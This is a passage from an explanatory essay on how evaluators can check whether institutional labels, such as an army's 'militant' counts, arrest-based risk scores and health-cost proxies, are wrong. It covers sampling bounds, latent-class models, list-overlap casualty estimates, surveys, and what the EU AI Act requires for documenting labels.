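In the invented record, 270 of the 670 recorded militants were civilians. A random sample of 100 would contain about 40 of these civilians, giving a 95 per cent interval of roughly 31 to 50 per cent for the civilian share. The interval is wide, but it rules out a nearly perfect record. Applied to all 670, it implies that the army wrongly counted between about 210 and 335 civilians as militants.

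Investigators will seldom be able to settle every case. Suppose they settle only 60 of the 100 and find that 24 were civilians. The obvious estimate is 24 out of 60, or 40 per cent, but it assumes that the unsettled cases resemble the settled ones. They may not, because the villages that investigators can't reach may also be those where the army knew least about whom it was killing. Without that assumption, the evaluator can still calculate limits:

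minimum share wrong = wrong / sampled = 24/100 = 24%

maximum share wrong = (wrong + unsettled) / sampled = (24 + 40)/100 = 64%

Including sampling error widens the range to about 17 to 73 per cent. A larger sample would reduce the sampling error but would not narrow the gap between 24 and 64 per cent, which shrinks only if investigators settle more cases.

The sample has to be random. The five incidents Amnesty International investigated in Somalia were strong evidence that AFRICOM's count of zero was wrong, but Amnesty chose them because it had received reports of harm, so they can't be used to estimate how often the count was wrong. The investigators also need to apply the ordinary meaning of the label. Otherwise they can repeat the error in the training labels even with a random sample, like the one reportedly used to check Lavender.

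Sampling can also miss patterns that are visible only across many cases. Larson and Leach first estimated from a sample of 16,000 training pages that 8.1 per cent of the labels in RVL-CDIP were wrong. When they reviewed all the training pages, they found 9.0 per cent. The difference is small but too large to be sampling error, and they suggest that people who review a whole category see more of its borderline cases. Investigators who handle several similar strikes together might likewise notice a default that they could not see in any single strike.

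An audit also supplies the error rates that the record lacks, and a developer can use them to correct the model. The most useful design draws separate samples from groups that the model can distinguish. In the invented record, a sample of 50 recorded militants whom somebody had seen fighting would include about four civilians, and a sample of 50 whom nobody had seen fighting would include about 38. The developer could then adjust each group's scores to reflect its error rate. To look for fighters the army had missed, the developer would need a third sample from people recorded as civilians.

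### Comparing people with equal scores

When nobody can establish the truth in individual cases, an evaluator may still have a second measure of the same construct. The evaluator can use it to compare people from different groups who have the same score. If the score reflects the construct equally well for everyone, the groups should have similar averages on the second measure.

Obermeyer and colleagues' 2019 study of health spending compared patients' scores with their number of chronic conditions. At the score that automatically qualified a patient for extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* cites their estimate that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

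*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* points out that the model predicted costs equally well for both groups, so a test against its own label would have found no difference between them. The finding concerns one algorithm at one academic medical centre, a limit the researchers themselves noted, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

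The comparison assumes that the second measure doesn't share the first one's bias. Here the assumption is partly false, since patients who see doctors less often have fewer diagnoses as well as lower costs. But the missing diagnoses would make Black patients look healthier than they were, so the real gap was probably larger than the one Obermeyer and colleagues found. An imperfect second measure is still useful if the evaluator knows the direction of its error.

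An evaluator could check a militant classifier against an armed group's own death notices for its fighters. Suppose the men killed in two provinces had the same score, but the group published notices for 80 per cent of them in one province and 30 per cent in the other. Either the score exaggerates the number of fighters in the second province or the group publishes fewer notices there, and the evaluator would have to rule out the second explanation before concluding that the score is at fault. Convictions would be a poor check on a risk score based on arrests, because people are seldom convicted without being arrested.

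Outside researchers have also checked the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening condition. In their study, cited by Liu and colleagues, the model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital patients. Biased labels could cause such a failure, but so could using the model on a different population. An evaluator has to compare the definitions of sepsis to tell which was the cause.

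### Combining several imperfect sources

An evaluator may have several sources that all make mistakes. Chew and colleagues trace one way of combining them to Dawid and Skene (1979), who estimated the true labels and each annotator's error rates together. Their method is a latent-class model, so called because nobody observes the true class.

Suppose three sources each say whether a dead man was a militant. Let π be the true share of militants, aⱼ the chance that source j says "militant" about a real one, and bⱼ the chance that it says so about someone else. If the sources make their mistakes independently, then:

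P(all three say "militant") = π × a₁a₂a₃ + (1 − π) × b₁b₂b₃

Similar equations cover the other seven combinations of answers. An algorithm starts with a guess at the true labels, perhaps the majority answer, and calculates how often each source is wrong. It then uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. This generally requires at least three yes-or-no sources, because three give seven independent proportions for seven unknowns, while two give only three proportions for five unknowns.

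The assumption of independent mistakes is essential, and institutional labels often violate it. Take the 700 dead men of the invented record, of whom 400 were fighters. The first source is the army, which recorded 670 of them as militants. The second is a newspaper that copies the army's press releases. The third is a team of investigators who get every case right. Their answers form three combinations:

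| Army | Newspaper | Investigators | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militant | Militant | Militant | 400 |
| Militant | Militant | Civilian | 270 |
| Civilian | Civilian | Civilian | 30 |

The army and the newspaper always agree. If the model treats their errors as independent, the best explanation for this agreement is that both are always right. The model will therefore estimate that there were 670 militants and that the investigators, who in fact made no mistakes, missed 40 per cent of them.

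Adding more newspapers that copy the army would make this worse. Before fitting such a model, an evaluator has to find out where each source got its information and count sources with the same origin as one. Mikhaeil and colleagues also note that in models of this general kind, the data alone can't determine all the unknowns, so the user has to supply some of them from other knowledge.

Casualty monitors face the further problem of deaths that nobody recorded. They can estimate these from the overlap between lists of names. Suppose one list names 200 civilians, another names 150, and 100 names are on both. The second list contains half of the people on the first, so if it also contains half of all the dead, its 150 names imply a total of 300:

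estimated total = (names on first list × names on second list) / names on both = 200 × 150 / 100 = 300

The two lists contain 250 different people, so the estimate of 300 adds 50 whom neither recorded. It depends on matching names correctly, on both lists defining civilians the same way, and on a person's chance of being on one list not depending on whether they are on the other. Suppose both lists relied on reporters who could work only in the towns, and another 200 civilians died in the villages. The formula would still give 300, when the true total was 500. Lists that cover different places produce an estimate that is too high, because they have few names in common.

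With three or more lists, researchers can allow for some of these connections, but the estimate depends on how they do it. Peru's truth commission reported in 2003 that about 69,000 people had died in the country's internal conflict, nearly three times the number it had documented. In 2019 the economist Silvio Rendon reanalysed the lists under different assumptions and estimated about 48,000 deaths.

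If the US government published the names or places behind its drone strike totals, evaluators could match its records to those of Airwars and the Bureau. They could then distinguish deaths that officials missed from those they recorded under the wrong label.

### Surveys alongside police data

Police records omit crimes that never reached the police, but surveys can estimate how many there were. Researchers ask a random sample of residents whether they have been victims of a crime, or ask people in confidence about offences they have committed. The evaluator then divides the number of arrests by the estimated number of offences for each place or group and compares the results.

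Suppose a survey estimates 1,000 assaults in each of two districts of equal population, and police made 500 arrests in one and 250 in the other. If a model trained on arrests scores residents of the first district about twice as high on average, the difference reflects arrests rather than assaults.

The comparison depends on the survey's accuracy. Victims can describe an assailant, but victim surveys can't cover murder, and drug sales have no victim in the usual sense. When surveys ask people about their own offenses, some may conceal them, and the comparison misleads if one group conceals more than another. Direct observation can avoid this problem. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite studies that observed drug sales in Seattle and measured speeding from mobile phones.

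Surveys also describe groups and places, while a risk score applies to one person. A survey can show that arrests understate offending in Memphis, but not which residents reoffended. Surveys can still supply a number missing from a correction. Mikhaeil and colleagues, for example, adjusted their predictions using published research on how common diabetes is. A developer could similarly use a drug survey to estimate how the chance of arrest differs between districts.

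### Who decides what a label means

An institution might reply that none of this shows bias, because it is entitled to define its own categories. A legislature can decide that "recidivism" means a new arrest, and a platform can decide what it will remove. Thousands of staff have to be able to apply these rules, and a crude rule applied consistently may treat people more equally than reviewers' individual judgements would. Officials and courts can also change the rule openly. If a developer trains a model to depart from it, an unelected engineer's judgement replaces that of a body that answers to the public.

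Outside auditors also depend on rules of their own. Larson and Leach had to write the missing definitions for RVL-CDIP. They found some scanned cheques labelled "budget" and others labelled "invoice", and assigned all cheques to "budget" because that label was more common for them. This may partly explain why 1,846 of the 2,129 invoices they relabelled became budgets. The original "invoice" labels are wrong under their definitions, but another auditor could reasonably have chosen differently.

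The argument is sound for a label whose wording includes the rule, such as "arrested within two years" or "on the UN sanctions list". It is much weaker for "militant" or "high risk", because people read these words without ever seeing the rule. Someone who reads a press release about five dead terrorists assumes that all five belonged to a terrorist group. A judge may take "high risk" to mean a high chance of committing a crime. The institution can choose its definition, but it doesn't control how other people understand an ordinary word, and it may benefit from the misunderstanding.

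An evaluator can test a label by replacing it with the rule used to assign it. If the substitution would change a user's decision, the label implies something the rule doesn't support. For example, many people who were reassured by "we killed five militants" would not be reassured by "we killed five men whom we could not identify".

An army may define a militant as a member of an armed group, but also count unidentified men as militants by default until somebody clears them. The army can decide what the word means, but its default rule is a guess about the facts and can be wrong. If investigators establish that a dead man had no connection with any armed group, the label is wrong by the army's own definition.

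When people dispute what a label means, as with the man who cooked for an armed group, an evaluator should report a result for each definition. To make this possible, investigators need to record facts, such as whether someone fought or worked for the group, instead of a single verdict. In another hypothetical audit, investigators examine 100 people recorded as militants and find that 46 were fighting, 14 belonged to the group in other roles, and 24 had no part in it. They can't settle the remaining 16 cases.

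| Definition of a militant | Wrongly labelled, minimum | Wrongly labelled, maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Took part in the fighting | 38% | 54% |
| Belonged to the group in any role | 24% | 40% |

Missing evidence makes each range 16 points wide, and the difference between definitions accounts for another 14 points. More investigation would narrow the ranges but not the difference between definitions. People who disagree about how to classify the cook can still accept that about a quarter of the labels are wrong even under the definition most favourable to the army.

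The evaluator can test a model against both sets of labels in the same way. If it accepts definitions in its prompt, the evaluator can swap them to see whether the model's answers change, and use the investigators' facts to check whether those answers are right.

### What an evaluator needs to obtain

Most of these checks require information that only the institution has. An evaluator needs a document that sets out both the official rule and the unwritten conventions staff follow. Larson and Leach had no such document, and they don't know for certain who assigned the original labels. They revised their own criteria throughout the review as annotators met cases the criteria didn't cover.

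The evaluator also needs to know how cases without evidence are labeled by default, which ODNI described only in general terms. The date of each revision to the rules is needed to tell whether an old label was wrong or followed an old rule. Cases that staff could not decide should stay marked as undecided in the data, because an evaluator can't calculate minimum and maximum error rates if the institution has already turned them into yes-or-no labels. The evaluator needs a list of all the cases to draw a random sample.

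*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, which concerns hospital readmissions, asks evaluators whether the prediction target, or label, is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. A developer could answer "yes" without showing evidence, so the question is most useful if the answer must name the outside record that supports it.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Developers must manage how they collect and label data, and must state their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent". That comes close to requiring them to distinguish the label from the construct. They must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Ceccon and colleagues observe that such rules don't specify a method, so a developer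 might try to comply using only checks that share the label's error. Developers' technical documentation must describe labelling procedures where relevant, but the documentation goes to the authorities, and outside researchers have no general right to see it.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes tools that help police assess whether someone will reoffend, but not content moderation. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, but a platform could calculate these against its own reviewers' decisions.

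The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private company runs them. The exemption ends if a police force later uses the same system for law enforcement. The Act therefore requires a contractor that builds a reoffending score for a European police force to document how it labelled the data, but does not require one that builds a targeting system for a European army to record how it labels unidentified men.
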